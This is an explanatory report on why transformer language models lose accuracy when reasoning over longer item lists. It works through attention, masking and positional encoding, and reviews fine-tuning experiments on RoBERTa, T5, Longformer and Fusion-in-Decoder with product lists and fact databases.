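# Why transformer language models lose accuracy on item-list reasoning as the reasoning context grows longer

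## What is item-list reasoning, and how does a transformer read a list?

Item-list reasoning means answering a question whose answer depends on several items in the input. The items can be products, database records or one-sentence facts, and the question can require comparing, filtering, counting or combining them. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, can learn to answer such questions, but their accuracy tends to fall as the list gets longer.

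A shopping assistant offers a simple case. A customer asks for yogurt, and the shop's database returns five products (the values here are invented):

| Position | Yogurt | Price (dollars) | Rating | Diet | Flavour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3.55 | 4.1 | vegan | vanilla |
| 2 | B | 2.80 | 4.5 | organic | strawberry |
| 3 | C | 4.20 | 3.9 | vegan | mango |
| 4 | D | 3.10 | 4.7 | organic | vanilla |
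| 5 | E | 2.95 | 4.0 | vegan | plain |

The answer to "Which is the cheapest?" is B. The answer to "Is the second cheaper than the fourth?" is yes, and the answer to "How many are vegan?" is three. The setting comes from *Logical Reasoning for Task Oriented Dialogue Systems*, in which Beygi, Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues (2022) trained two transformers to answer a shopper's questions about products with these four attributes.

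A language model takes in text, so the table first has to become sentences. Beygi and colleagues used two templates, one for what an item is ("Yogurt Anisakis is a yogurt") and one for a single attribute ("Yogurt Anisakis has attribute price with value 3.55"). Five yogurts with four attributes each come to 25 statements, which they shuffled and placed after the customer's question. Those statements form the reasoning context, the part of the input that holds the items. The item count, n, is five.

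### What list questions demand

*Neural Databases* (Thorne, Yazdani and colleagues, 2020) applies the categories of database queries to facts written as plain sentences, distinguishing lookups, joins, and aggregations such as count, minimum and maximum. Slightly finer categories help with the yogurts.

| Type | Example | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | What does D cost? | one yogurt |
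| Comparison | Is the second cheaper than the fourth? | two yogurts |
| Extreme | Which is the cheapest? | every yogurt |
| Filter | Which are not vegan? | every yogurt |
| Count | How many are vegan? | every yogurt |
| Join | Which come from a Greek company? | every yogurt, plus facts about the makers |

In a lookup or a comparison, the remaining yogurts are distractors, items that do not bear on the question. The other question types depend on the whole list. Finding an extreme and counting are both forms of aggregation, which means computing one answer from many items, but overlooking an item is much more likely to make a count wrong. A model that overlooks C can still name the cheapest yogurt, because C is not the cheapest. A model that overlooks A, C, or E when counting the vegan yogurts gets the wrong number.

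Filtering has an added difficulty because the answer can grow with the list. Thorne, Silvestri and colleagues (2021) note in *Database Reasoning Over Text* that a query over a large collection of facts may have hundreds or thousands of answers. Their example of a join, "Whose spouse is a doctor?", combines a fact about a marriage with a fact about a job, and a model can't tell which job facts matter until it knows the marriages. Real questions often mix types. "The cheapest one without strawberry" is a filter followed by an extreme, and its answer is E.

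### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer works on tokens, which are chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, shows that models differ in how they split the same word, so a yogurt's price may be one token in one model and several in another. Each token enters the model as a vector, a row of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from other tokens, then a small feed-forward network reworks each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. The original transformer had six such layers in each of its two halves; current large models have from 12 to more than 100.

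The attention step comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. For every token, the layer computes three further vectors by multiplying the token's vector by three matrices whose entries the model learned in training. The query represents what the token needs, the key what it has to offer, and the value the information it will pass on. Stacking these vectors into matrices Q, K and V gives the formula:

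$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product of Q and K contains one score for each pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The score is large when the two vectors point the same way. The formula divides each score by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, because very large scores make training stall. The softmax then turns one token's scores into attention weights, which are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The token's output is the average of all the values, using these weights.

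Take just A, B and C, and the question "What does the strawberry one cost?" To keep the arithmetic short, let a single vector stand for each yogurt and let $d_k$ be 4, so that its square root is 2. Suppose the question's query has a dot product of 6 with B's key and of 2 with the keys of A and C. Dividing by 2 gives scores of 1 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 2.72, 20.09 and 2.72, and divides each by their sum, 25.52. The weights come out as 0.1065, 0.787 and 0.1065. If each value held nothing but a price, the output would be

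0.1065 × 3.55 + 0.787 × 2.80 + 0.1065 × 4.20 ≈ 3.03.

That is close to B's price of 2.80 but not equal to it. Attention returns a weighted average, and the softmax gives every item some weight, so the prices of A and C also affect the result, as would the price of a fourth yogurt. A wider gap between B's score and the others reduces their effect. With a dot product of 14 for B instead of 6, the output would be 2.81.

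Real models have more attention heads and layers than this toy model. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original transformer, and each head has its own query, key and value matrices. One head might match flavours while another gathers prices. An early layer can attach a price to a yogurt's name, and a later one can then compare yogurts.

### Which tokens can attend to which

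The formula by itself lets every token draw on every other token. A mask restricts this by setting chosen scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The three main transformer designs differ mostly in where they apply a mask.

An encoder model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, lets each token use information from every other token. The token for C's price can draw on E's price and on the question, wherever they appear in the input. The model produces a vector for each token rather than a written answer, so users add a small final layer that picks a label such as true or false.

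An encoder-decoder model has two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, the main example here. T5's encoder lets every token in the list attend to every other token. Its decoder then writes the answer one token at a time, attending to the tokens it has already written and, through a separate cross-attention step, to the encoder's entire output.

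A decoder-only model has a single stack in which each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. GPT-4 and Gemini are decoder-only, and Barolo notes that "large language model" now mostly refers to this design. In a list of five items, A to E, the tokens that describe A cannot draw on the other items because those come later. Only tokens at or after the end of the list can draw on all five.

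The position of the question also matters. Beygi and colleagues put it before the list. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions over long collections of text, puts it at the end so that a model can process one collection once and reuse the work for 25 questions. The drawback is that a decoder-only model computes the vectors for each record before it reads the question, so those vectors cannot depend on the question.

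A model trained with one kind of mask can be trained further with the other. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes experiments that further trained Gemma, a family of decoder-only models from Google, with either kind of mask.

### Why a list needs positions

The attention formula does not depend on order. Raffel and colleagues call self-attention an operation on sets, so if A and C swap places in the example above, each keeps its weight. Without some signal of order, an encoder could not answer "Is the second cheaper than the fourth?" It could not answer "Which is the cheapest?" either, because it would receive five names and five prices with nothing to tie 2.80 to B. Shuffling the yogurts does not change which one is cheapest, but the order of the words inside each item still matters.

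Transformers therefore use a positional encoding, a signal that gives each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine values to each token's vector, partly because they thought this might let the model handle sequences longer than those in training. T5 instead adds a learned number to each attention score according to the distance between the two tokens. Each head has 32 of these numbers, and all distances beyond 128 tokens share one. The 25 yogurt statements run well past 128 tokens, so a single T5 layer treats statements 150 and 250 tokens away as equally distant. Later layers can recover some of the difference by combining local information from earlier ones.

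### Fine-tuning and exact match

Developers usually train these models in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning (surveyed in Helwe, Clavel and Suchanek, 2021, *Reasoning with Transformer-based Models*). Pre-training uses a very large body of unlabelled text; BERT, for example, learned by predicting hidden words. Fine-tuning then continues the training on examples of one task. For list questions, each example consists of a question, a reasoning context and the correct answer.

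Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss. When there is one correct answer, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Beygi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to choose between true and false, and a version of T5 to write out answers such as a product's name. They drew the training and test examples from separate catalogues so that memorised attribute values would not help.

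In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new inputs of the same kind and length as the training inputs. For written answers, the common measure is exact match, which *Neural Databases* (Thorne and colleagues) defines as 1 if the model's answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Exact match is strict, especially on long answers. If the vegan yogurts are A, C and E and a model lists only A and C, it scores 0 even though both listed items are correct. Its F1 score, which balances the share of listed items that are correct against the share of correct items that are listed, is 0.8. For numerical answers, Bertsch and colleagues give partial credit equal to 0.75 raised to the power of the absolute error, so an answer of four vegan yogurts instead of three scores 0.75.

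Scores also need to be compared with guessing. Random guessing gets about half of a balanced set of true-or-false questions right at any list length, but a random pick of the cheapest yogurt is right one time in five with five yogurts and one time in fifty with fifty. The same accuracy can therefore mean different things on different question types, and when the question is to pick one item, a fall in accuracy on longer lists partly reflects the lower chance of guessing correctly.

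### Three meanings of a longer context

Suppose the shop returns fifty yogurts instead of five. To answer "How many are vegan?", the model has to check the 45 extra yogurts too. For "What does D cost?", they are distractors. So a longer list can give the model more items to combine or more to ignore, depending on the question.

Experimenters can vary the number of items and the length of the text separately. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) kept the task fixed and changed only the surrounding text. In one of their tasks, two sentences each compare the ages of two people, and the question asks about a pair that neither sentence compares directly. The researchers embedded the relevant paragraphs in irrelevant text until the input reached about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 tokens. In another version, they only repeated the relevant paragraphs, which added tokens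 without adding distractors or new facts. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied both quantities by asking models to count between 1 and 20 records scattered through a passage of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

Distractors also differ in how closely they resemble the relevant items. Shan and colleagues scattered their records through ordinary prose, such as Paul Graham's essays, which looks nothing like a record. A non-vegan yogurt looks almost exactly like a vegan one, so a model counting vegan yogurts has to read whether each is listed as vegan. Most tests of long inputs require finding a few relevant passages amid noise, so Bertsch and colleagues built *Oolong*, in which some questions require every line.

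Adding either relevant items or distractors to a list can lower in-distribution accuracy. A model trained on thousands of fifty-item lists may still answer them less reliably than five-item lists. A separate problem arises when the test list is longer than any in training, as when a model fine-tuned on lists of up to five yogurts is given fifty. Staying accurate on these longer lists is called length generalisation. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) defines it as extrapolating from shorter training sequences to longer test ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a model trained on inputs of bounded length to be correct at every length.

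A list can be longer in tokens or in items. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) separated the two with a task called parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. In one experiment, every string had 30 digits, but the training strings had 10 to 20 ones and the test strings had 1 to 30. Some test strings therefore had more ones than any training string, but no more tokens. Similarly, a list of yogurts with short enough descriptions can hold more items than any training list without having more tokens.

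A researcher can distinguish a failure of length generalisation from an in-distribution loss by adding fifty-item lists to the training data. If the accuracy gap between five-item and fifty-item lists closes, the unfamiliar length caused it, and any gap that remains is an in-distribution loss. This test works well for fine-tuned models, because the researcher controls their training lists. It is much harder to apply to large commercial decoder-only models, whose developers usually keep the detailed composition of their training data private, as Barolo notes. An outsider therefore often cannot know whether a list of a thousand records is longer than the lists the model trained on.

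## How much accuracy do RoBERTa and T5 lose between one item and five?

Beygi and colleagues generated all the lists they used for fine-tuning, so they knew what list lengths their models were trained on. Their RoBERTa model answered 90% of true-or-false questions correctly when the list held two items and 77% when it held five. Their T5 model fell from 98.5% with one item to 90.0% with five on its harder questions. After the researchers changed the training data, RoBERTa reached 98.7% on lists of up to five items, which suggests that the loss at five items was not a fixed limit of the architecture. These results date from 2022, and the models are tiny by current standards.

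### How a program produced the training data

Beygi and colleagues wanted to improve shopping assistants by having a language model answer requests from the product list already in the conversation. After a search, an assistant has the products and their prices, but it can't act on "Add the cheapest to my cart" unless a developer has written a rule for that request or the software queries the database again.

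Their program built each example in four steps. It picked between zero and five items of one type at random, then turned them into the shuffled template statements described earlier. Next it filled in question templates that the researchers had written by hand, each with several wordings. Some involve negation ("I don't want anything vegan") and some combine two conditions ("Which is the cheapest one and doesn't have strawberry?"). Last, it calculated the correct answer from the item data, so nobody had to label anything. The answers take five forms:

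| Customer's request | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Is the first one cheaper than the second one? | inform, then true or false |
| Which one is the cheapest? | inform, then the item's name |
| Add the cheapest to my cart. | select, then the item's name |
| I want it cheaper than $2. (nothing in the list qualifies) | less-than price 2 |
| Find yogurt. | NoAnswer |

The fourth form is a constraint, which the assistant sends to the product database as a new search. Constraints can also depend on the items. In one example, the correct output for "Anything more popular?" is "more-than rating 4.5", where the 4.5 comes from the ratings in the list.

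The data covered ten diets and 10,000 flavours, with separate catalogues for training and testing.

### RoBERTa from two items to five

The first experiment used RoBERTa-base, an encoder model with 12 layers and 125 million parameters (parameter count from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, 2019). Beygi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 120,000 true-or-false examples, then tested it on 25,000 others. The items had only the two numerical attributes, price and rating, so each item took three statements, and a list grew from 6 statements with two items to 15 with five. Typical questions asked whether a particular item had the lowest price, or whether one item cost less than another.

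RoBERTa scored 90% with two items, 88% with three and 77% with five. In each case, the training and test lists appear to have had the same number of items. If so, unfamiliar list lengths did not cause the 13-point fall.

The size of the fall is hard to interpret because Beygi and colleagues did not report how many of the correct answers were "true". If the program asked of every item whether it was the cheapest, half of those answers would be true with two items, but only a fifth with five. A model that always answered "false" would then score 50% on these questions at two items and 80% at five. Comparisons between two items have no such imbalance. Depending on the mix of questions, 77% could be well above the score of a trivial strategy or only a little above it, and the fall from 90% may understate what RoBERTa lost.

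### T5 from one item to five

The second experiment avoids most of this problem because the model had to write out an answer, such as an item's name. Beygi and colleagues started from a T5-small model from *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020), which trained T5 models on eight question-answering datasets with four kinds of answer, always placing the question before the passage. Beygi and colleagues kept that order and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples. T5-small has about 60 million parameters, roughly half as many as RoBERTa-base.

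The table gives exact match in percent. "One attribute" means a request such as "Give me something organic", and "two attributes" means one such as "Something cheaper than $100 but not vegan".

| Items | Answer in list, one attribute | Answer in list, two attributes | Constraint, one attribute | Constraint, two attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 99.5 | 98.6 |
| 1 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 97.8 |
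| 2 | 97.3 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 96.7 |
| 3 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| 4 | 96.0 | 91.5 | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| 5 | 95.5 | 90.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |

Each score is based on at least 5,000 test questions, so chance could shift it by a few tenths of a point. The drop from 97.3% to 97.0% therefore means little, but the overall drops are far too large to be noise. Between one item and five, the error rate rises from 1.4% to 4.5% with one attribute and from 1.5% to 10.0%, nearly sevenfold, with two.

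Accuracy in the constraint columns also falls, even though a constraint is mostly a rewording of the customer's request. This is probably because the model must first check every item in the list to see whether any already meets the request.

In side tests, T5 correctly answered 95% of the questions with spoken-style numbers ("cheaper than five dollars") and recognised every request that needed no reasoning, such as "Checkout please". It scored only 33% on 3,000 questions about calories, an attribute it had not trained on, but fine-tuning on 100 further examples raised this to 80%.

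### Items missing from long answers

Beygi and colleagues found that accuracy fell in both models as the number of items grew. When several items satisfy a request, the correct answer lists them all, but T5 left some out once the answer passed a certain length. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of both writing long outputs and reasoning over more matching items. They don't report how often it happened, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 98.5% to 90.0% comes from omissions. The share could be large, because exact match gives no partial credit and longer lists tend to have more matches.

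Pal and Baral (2021), in *Investigating Numeracy Learning Ability of a Text-to-Text Transfer Model*, saw the same kind of error in a simpler setting. They fine-tuned T5 models to find the smallest number in a list or to sort the list. T5-large (770 million parameters) found the smallest of ten numbers below 100 every time, but it sorted only 69.7% of such lists correctly in ascending order. The faulty sorted lists sometimes lacked one or two numbers, repeated a number or had one out of place. A model can therefore pick one item from a list reliably and still fail when it has to write out the whole list, but sorting also needs more comparisons, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of output length.

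### Would a small, independent chance of error per item explain the fall?

Suppose a model answers correctly only if it handles every item correctly, and it handles each item correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others. Its accuracy on n items is then p^n. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same formula for reasoning in N steps, as (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the chance of an error at one step. *Faith and Fate* (2023) derives a similar exponential decline for a model that has to apply the same function n times. That derivation also assumes that the model combines the n results perfectly and that wrong intermediate results rarely lead to a right answer.

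The calculation here is this report's own, since Beygi and colleagues fitted no formula to their scores. Choosing p to match the two-attribute score at five items gives p = 0.979, or about a 2% chance of error per item. The table compares the resulting scores with the observed ones and with a simple rule that subtracts two points per item.

| Items | Observed | p^n, with p = 0.979 | 100 − 2n |
|---|---|---|---|
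| 1 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98 |
| 2 | 95.0 | 95.9 | 96 |
| 3 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 94 |
| 4 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 92 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90 |

The independent-error formula is never off by more than one point. A stricter test uses no fitted number. A request with two attributes requires two checks per item instead of one, so if errors are independent, the two-attribute scores should equal the one-attribute scores squared. Squaring gives 97.2, 94.7, 94.1, 92.2 and 91.2%, all within 1.3 points of the observed scores. The T5 results are therefore about what a small, steady chance of error per check would produce, and they show no sign of a sudden breakdown between one item and five.

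The straight-line rule fits equally well, so the formula's good fit does not show that T5 goes through the items one at a time or that its errors are independent. The two diverge only on longer lists. At 25 items the formula predicts 59% and the line 50%; at 50 items they predict 35% and zero. Results on databases of 25 or more facts are a better guide than either extrapolation. The formula also comes close to RoBERTa's true-or-false scores (p = 0.949 gives 90, 85 and 77%), but it can't be right for true-or-false questions in general, because it falls towards zero on long lists while guessing keeps accuracy near 50%.

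The assumptions may also be wrong. When a question asks for the cheapest item, an error on one item may not make the answer wrong. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list and adding long numbers. They report that a formula of the p^n kind does not fit their data well and that errors at different points of an answer appear to be correlated. In their model, small errors in attention build up over the input and cause a wrong answer once they pass a threshold, so accuracy stays close to 100% on short inputs before it drops. T5's scores show no such flat stretch, but five list lengths are too few to choose between this model and the p^n formula.

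Accuracy can also change with list length far more erratically than either account allows. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight chat models to count the words in lists of 3 to 15. Average accuracy on lists of common words ranged from about 30% to 89%, so even much larger decoder-only models miscount short lists. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5-32B was always right on lists of ten words but right only 5% of the time on lists of eleven, because it tended to give an even number. Independent errors on single items would instead make accuracy decline smoothly as lists grow.

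### Training with clues

Beygi and colleagues tried to improve RoBERTa by adding clues to its training lists. The clues were extra sentences stating relations the model would otherwise have to infer. Beygi and colleagues intended them only for training, since a customer's real list would not contain them.

A comparative clue relates two items that are neighbours when sorted by an attribute. For the five yogurts of the earlier example, which run B, E, D, A, C from cheapest to most expensive, the clues might be "B is cheaper than E", "D is pricier than E", "D is cheaper than A" and "C is pricier than A". The program chose the direction of each comparison at random, regardless of the question. To answer "Is B cheaper than D?", a model can reverse the second clue to "E is cheaper than D" and combine it with the first. The researchers hoped the model would learn such inversions and chains from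 examples. A superlative clue names the item with the highest or lowest value, as in "B is the cheapest".

When the same kinds of clue appeared in both training and test lists, RoBERTa's accuracy was higher at every item count:

| Items | No clues | Comparative clues | Comparative and superlative clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 91% | 93% |

With four neighbouring pairs and two attributes, the clues would add eight sentences to the 15 statements of a five-item list, yet accuracy on those lists rose by 14 points. The amount of text therefore can't explain why RoBERTa reached only 77%. Comparing the numbers seems to have been the harder part, and the clues supplied some of the comparisons. Even with the clues, accuracy fell by four to six points between two items and five.

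### Did a fixed item count in training cause the loss?

Beygi and colleagues next tested whether a model trained on long lists also handles shorter ones. They trained RoBERTa only on five-item lists with clues, then tested it on lists without clues.

| Items in the test list | Trained on five items with comparative clues | Trained on five items with both kinds of clue | Trained without clues, same item count |
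|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 76% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 71% | 88% |
| 5 | 67% | 69% | 77% |

They concluded that a model trained on a fixed number of items does not generalise to other list sizes. The table doesn't establish this, because the test lists varied in length and also lacked the clues. The lowest scores, 67% and 69%, were on five-item lists without clues, the same length as in training. The same models scored 91% and 93% on five-item lists with clues, so removing the clues alone lowered accuracy by 24 points. The models had probably learned to rely on the clues instead of comparing the prices.

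The item count may still have a smaller effect. The clue-trained models trailed the models trained without clues by 8 to 10 points at five items, but by 14 to 18 points at two and three. The wider gap is consistent with a penalty for unfamiliar list sizes, although it could have other causes. A clean test would be to train RoBERTa on five-item lists without clues and test it on two- and three-item lists without clues. Beygi and colleagues do not report that combination.

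### Mixed training removes most of the loss

In the final RoBERTa experiment, each training list had a random number of items, up to five, and came at random with no clues, comparative clues, or both kinds of clues. The model scored 98.7% on test lists without clues and 99.7% on lists with either set of clues.

The 98.7% accuracy covers all lists of up to five items, so it isn't directly comparable with the 77% on five-item lists alone. If list sizes from zero to five were equally common in the test, five-item lists made up about a sixth of it, or more if longer lists came with more questions. Even if every wrong answer came from a five-item list, accuracy on those lists would still be about 92%. Different training data therefore raised the same architecture's accuracy on the same kind of list by at least 15 points. Most of the 23% of errors at five items came from what the model had learned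 rather than from a limit on what RoBERTa could represent.

It is unclear which change helped, because Beygi and colleagues did not test varied item counts without clues, or clues with a fixed item count and clue-free lists mixed in. Other work makes both plausible. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained a larger RoBERTa to judge whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. After training on questions that could be answered by lookup, the model scored 11.2% on questions needing five reasoning steps. After training on questions needing zero to three steps, it scored 97.6%. So, at least in that task, training on varied difficulties can carry over to harder cases.

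Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, studied something closer to clues. They trained small decoder-only models to sort lists of up to 20 numbers and also to name the number that follows a given one in sorted order. On lists of 100 numbers, the extra task raised accuracy from under 1% to 92.6%. A different extra task, naming the less frequent of two numbers, gave worse results than no extra task. The benefit evidently depends on which sub-skill the extra task trains, so the success of the mixed training doesn't mean that any clue would have worked.

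### How far the results carry

Beygi and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data always contain some unintended structure, but they think their true-or-false questions suffer less from this because a model can only get them right by reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) give good reason to doubt this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They trained BERT on true-or-false logic problems generated in two ways, either by writing the rules first and working out the answers, or by fixing the answers first and writing rules to match. BERT trained on the first kind scored 95.5% or more on new problems of that kind, but its accuracy on the second kind fell to 57.3% at the greatest reasoning depth, even though the logic was the same.

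BERT had learned statistical regularities, such as the fact that a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. Item count could be a similar cue for yogurts, because each item is less likely to be the cheapest in a longer list. That cue alone could not produce 98.7%, but a high score on template data doesn't guarantee the same score on lists from another source. Clark and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when people rephrased their template sentences. Their best model, trained only on templates, scored 66.6% on the rephrased problems, and a model also trained on rephrased examples scored 98.8%.

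The loss also depends on model size. Pal and Baral's T5-small found the smallest number in 90.5% of three-number lists, 86.5% of five-number lists and 65.9% of ten-number lists, with all numbers below 100. T5-large scored between 99.4% and 100% at all three lengths, so the loss that Beygi and colleagues measured in a small T5 might have been much smaller in a bigger one. Larger models also mostly did better on numbers above the training range, but they still made many mistakes. After training on numbers below 10,000, T5-small found the smallest of ten larger numbers in 17.1% of lists and T5-large in 58.2%. After training only on numbers below 100, T5-large did so in 0.5% of lists, compared with 10% for random guessing.

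## What happens to encoder-decoder models when the list has 25 facts or more?

Beygi and colleagues tested lists of no more than five items. Two earlier studies by Thorne and colleagues gave T5 longer lists of one-sentence facts, and the results depended heavily on the type of question. With 50 short facts in its input, T5 answered lookups and joins almost perfectly but miscounted. With 25 longer and more varied facts, it scored 65.96% on a mix of questions, compared with 85.59% when the input held only the facts each question needed. Newer encoder-decoder models can read inputs about a hundred times longer, but nobody appears to have tested them on questions like these.

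### Fifty short facts

In *Neural Databases*, Thorne and colleagues aimed to build a database that stores plain sentences instead of tables. They took facts about seven relationships, such as who employs whom, from Wikidata, a public collection of structured facts. They turned these into sentences using 5 to 14 templates per relationship. Each database held 50 facts and came with 100 to 200 questions. In total, there were 60,000 training questions and 6,000 test questions.

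T5 might have already learned some of the answers, because the facts are true of the real world. To guard against this, the researchers added invented people with simple traits, such as liking coffee. They also dated every fact and question so that the input sometimes left out the fact a question needed. The correct answer was then "NULL", meaning that the database has no answer.

When T5 received only the facts a question needed, it was near perfect on lookups and joins but poor on aggregation and on questions with many answers. Another version, which read all 50 facts for every question, was still near perfect on lookups and joins, so dozens of irrelevant facts did little to reduce its accuracy on them. It scored 99.2% on yes-or-no questions that needed a join. The researchers caution that a model can sometimes guess yes-or-no answers from other cues, but the model was also near perfect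 on questions that required writing out a name.

The same version did badly on counts. On questions with several answers, its exact match was low but its F1 was high. T5 therefore usually found most of the right items but left some out or added a wrong one, much as Beygi and colleagues' T5 did with the yogurts.

Shortening the list first did not solve the problem. Thorne and colleagues also gave T5 only the five facts ranked highest by TF-IDF, a search method that looks for words shared by the fact and the question. Accuracy stayed at 98.05% on lookups but fell to 68.02% on joins and 31.06% on counts. Five facts are too few when the correct count is eight, for example. Accuracy on minimum and maximum questions was zero, because "Who is the oldest?" has no words in common with "John was born in 1962".

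### Twenty-five longer facts

*Database Reasoning Over Text* introduced WikiNLDB, a dataset with databases of 25 to 1,000 facts. Thorne and colleagues covered 25 relationships and took their sentences from a collection that a language model had written from structured facts. The sentences are 30 to 50 tokens long, and many state several things at once, such as a person's birthplace, university and career.

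The researchers fine-tuned T5, Longformer and Fusion-in-Decoder on the 25-fact databases. Longformer and Fusion-in-Decoder save computation by letting fewer tokens attend to each other. The scores combine exact match for single answers with F1 for sets, and each is averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Only the relevant facts (%) | Whole database of 25 facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 85.59 | 65.96 |
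| Longformer | 76.43 | 58.58 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 39.61 | 23.18 |

Distractors cost every model between 16 and 20 points. T5 also made errors on 14% of the questions when there were no distractors at all, and those errors were spread unevenly:

| Question type | T5 with only the relevant facts (%) |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 99.34 |
| Set of answers | 89.19 |
| Count | 87.33 |
| Minimum or maximum | 78.23 |

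The low score for minimum and maximum is more likely to come from large numbers than from overlooked facts, which would cause errors in counts more often. One WikiNLDB question, for example, is about the highest yearly attendance among several museums and parks, and the answer is 5,839,197. Pal and Baral's T5 models also did worse on numbers larger than those in training.

A further breakdown of the scores without distractors gives the clearest evidence that item count itself matters. Thorne and colleagues use "support set" for the smallest group of facts that yields one part of an answer. If two people work for Yale Law School, counting its employees takes two support sets, one for each person. Accuracy fell as the number of support sets grew, even though every fact in the input was relevant. Questions with more support sets often have longer answers too, so the breakdown does not separate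 the difficulty of combining facts from the difficulty of writing longer answers.

The p^n formula and the straight line both fitted T5's scores on one to five yogurts, but the near-perfect lookups among 50 facts rule them out as general laws. A lookup evidently does not carry a fixed chance of error for every item in the list. The 65.96% on 25 facts is close to the 59% that the formula predicts, but the match means little because WikiNLDB includes yes-or-no questions and gives partial credit for sets, and because 25 yogurts would have taken up 125 sentences instead of 25.

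WikiNLDB has no whole-database scores for lists longer than 25 facts, because the researchers had to select facts from the larger databases before running the model. A database of 1,000 facts is 30,000 to 50,000 tokens long, and encoder-decoder models at the time were usually limited to 512 or 1,024 tokens.

### How the three models attend across facts

The full attention in T5's encoder requires a lot of computation on long lists. If each of the 25 facts has 40 tokens, the list has 1,000 tokens, and every attention head in every encoder layer computes a million scores. Doubling the length of the list quadruples that number.

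Fusion-in-Decoder reduces the encoder's computation by pairing each fact with the question and encoding each pair separately. Ignoring the question's tokens, 25 facts of 40 tokens each need only 40,000 attention scores, and this count grows linearly with the number of facts. The decoder is the first part of the model to combine the facts, and it attends to all the encoded facts as it writes the answer.

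An encoder that processes facts separately cannot combine them. For example, answering "Whose spouse is a doctor?" from the facts "Sheryl is Nicholas's wife" and "Nicholas is a doctor" requires joining the two. In T5, the tokens of the first fact can attend to the second, so the vector for "Sheryl" can include the information that her husband is a doctor. The decoder then only has to pick out the names whose vectors include it. Fusion-in-Decoder encodes the two facts separately, so Sheryl's vector cannot include her husband's job. The decoder has to match spouses to jobs itself, through the vectors of the few answer tokens it has written so far.

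Aggregation is also difficult because no museum's vector can reflect whether another museum has more visitors, so the decoder has to make all the comparisons. When the task is to count the people who work for Yale Law School, each fact alone shows whether a person qualifies, but the decoder still has to do the whole tally. Consistent with this, *Neural Databases* (Thorne et al.) reports that Fusion-in-Decoder matched T5 on lookups but failed on joins and aggregation, even when it received only the relevant facts.

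Longformer falls between the two. Its tokens attend to their neighbours within a window, and the question's tokens attend to the whole input. If the window spans five facts, the first and the twentieth can exchange information only indirectly, through the question or through overlapping windows over several layers. Thorne and colleagues point out that Longformer could behave like Fusion-in-Decoder when the facts a question needs fall in different windows. Windowed attention probably does not explain all of Longformer's nine-point deficit against T5 when the models are given only the relevant facts, because a handful of facts should often fit in one window. The two models also had different pre-training.

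The researchers concluded from these failures that a transformer should process only a few facts at a time, and they built a modular system on that principle.

### Why distractors hurt in one study and barely in the other

The two studies found different effects from distractors. T5 handled a whole database of 50 facts in 2020 but lost almost 20 points on a whole database of 25 facts in 2021. The studies' data differ in several ways.

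| | *Neural Databases* | *Database Reasoning Over Text* |
|---|---|---|
| Facts per database | 50 | 25 |
| Relationships | 7 | 25 |
| Source of the sentences | 5 to 14 templates per relationship | written by a language model |
| Training questions | 60,000 | about 32,000 |

Length in tokens may explain the difference. Item count clearly does not, since the list with fewer items did more harm. At 30 to 50 tokens per fact, 25 facts make 750 to 1,250 tokens, and 50 short template sentences may well make fewer. If the software cut off the input at 1,024 tokens, some of the 2021 databases would have lost their last facts.

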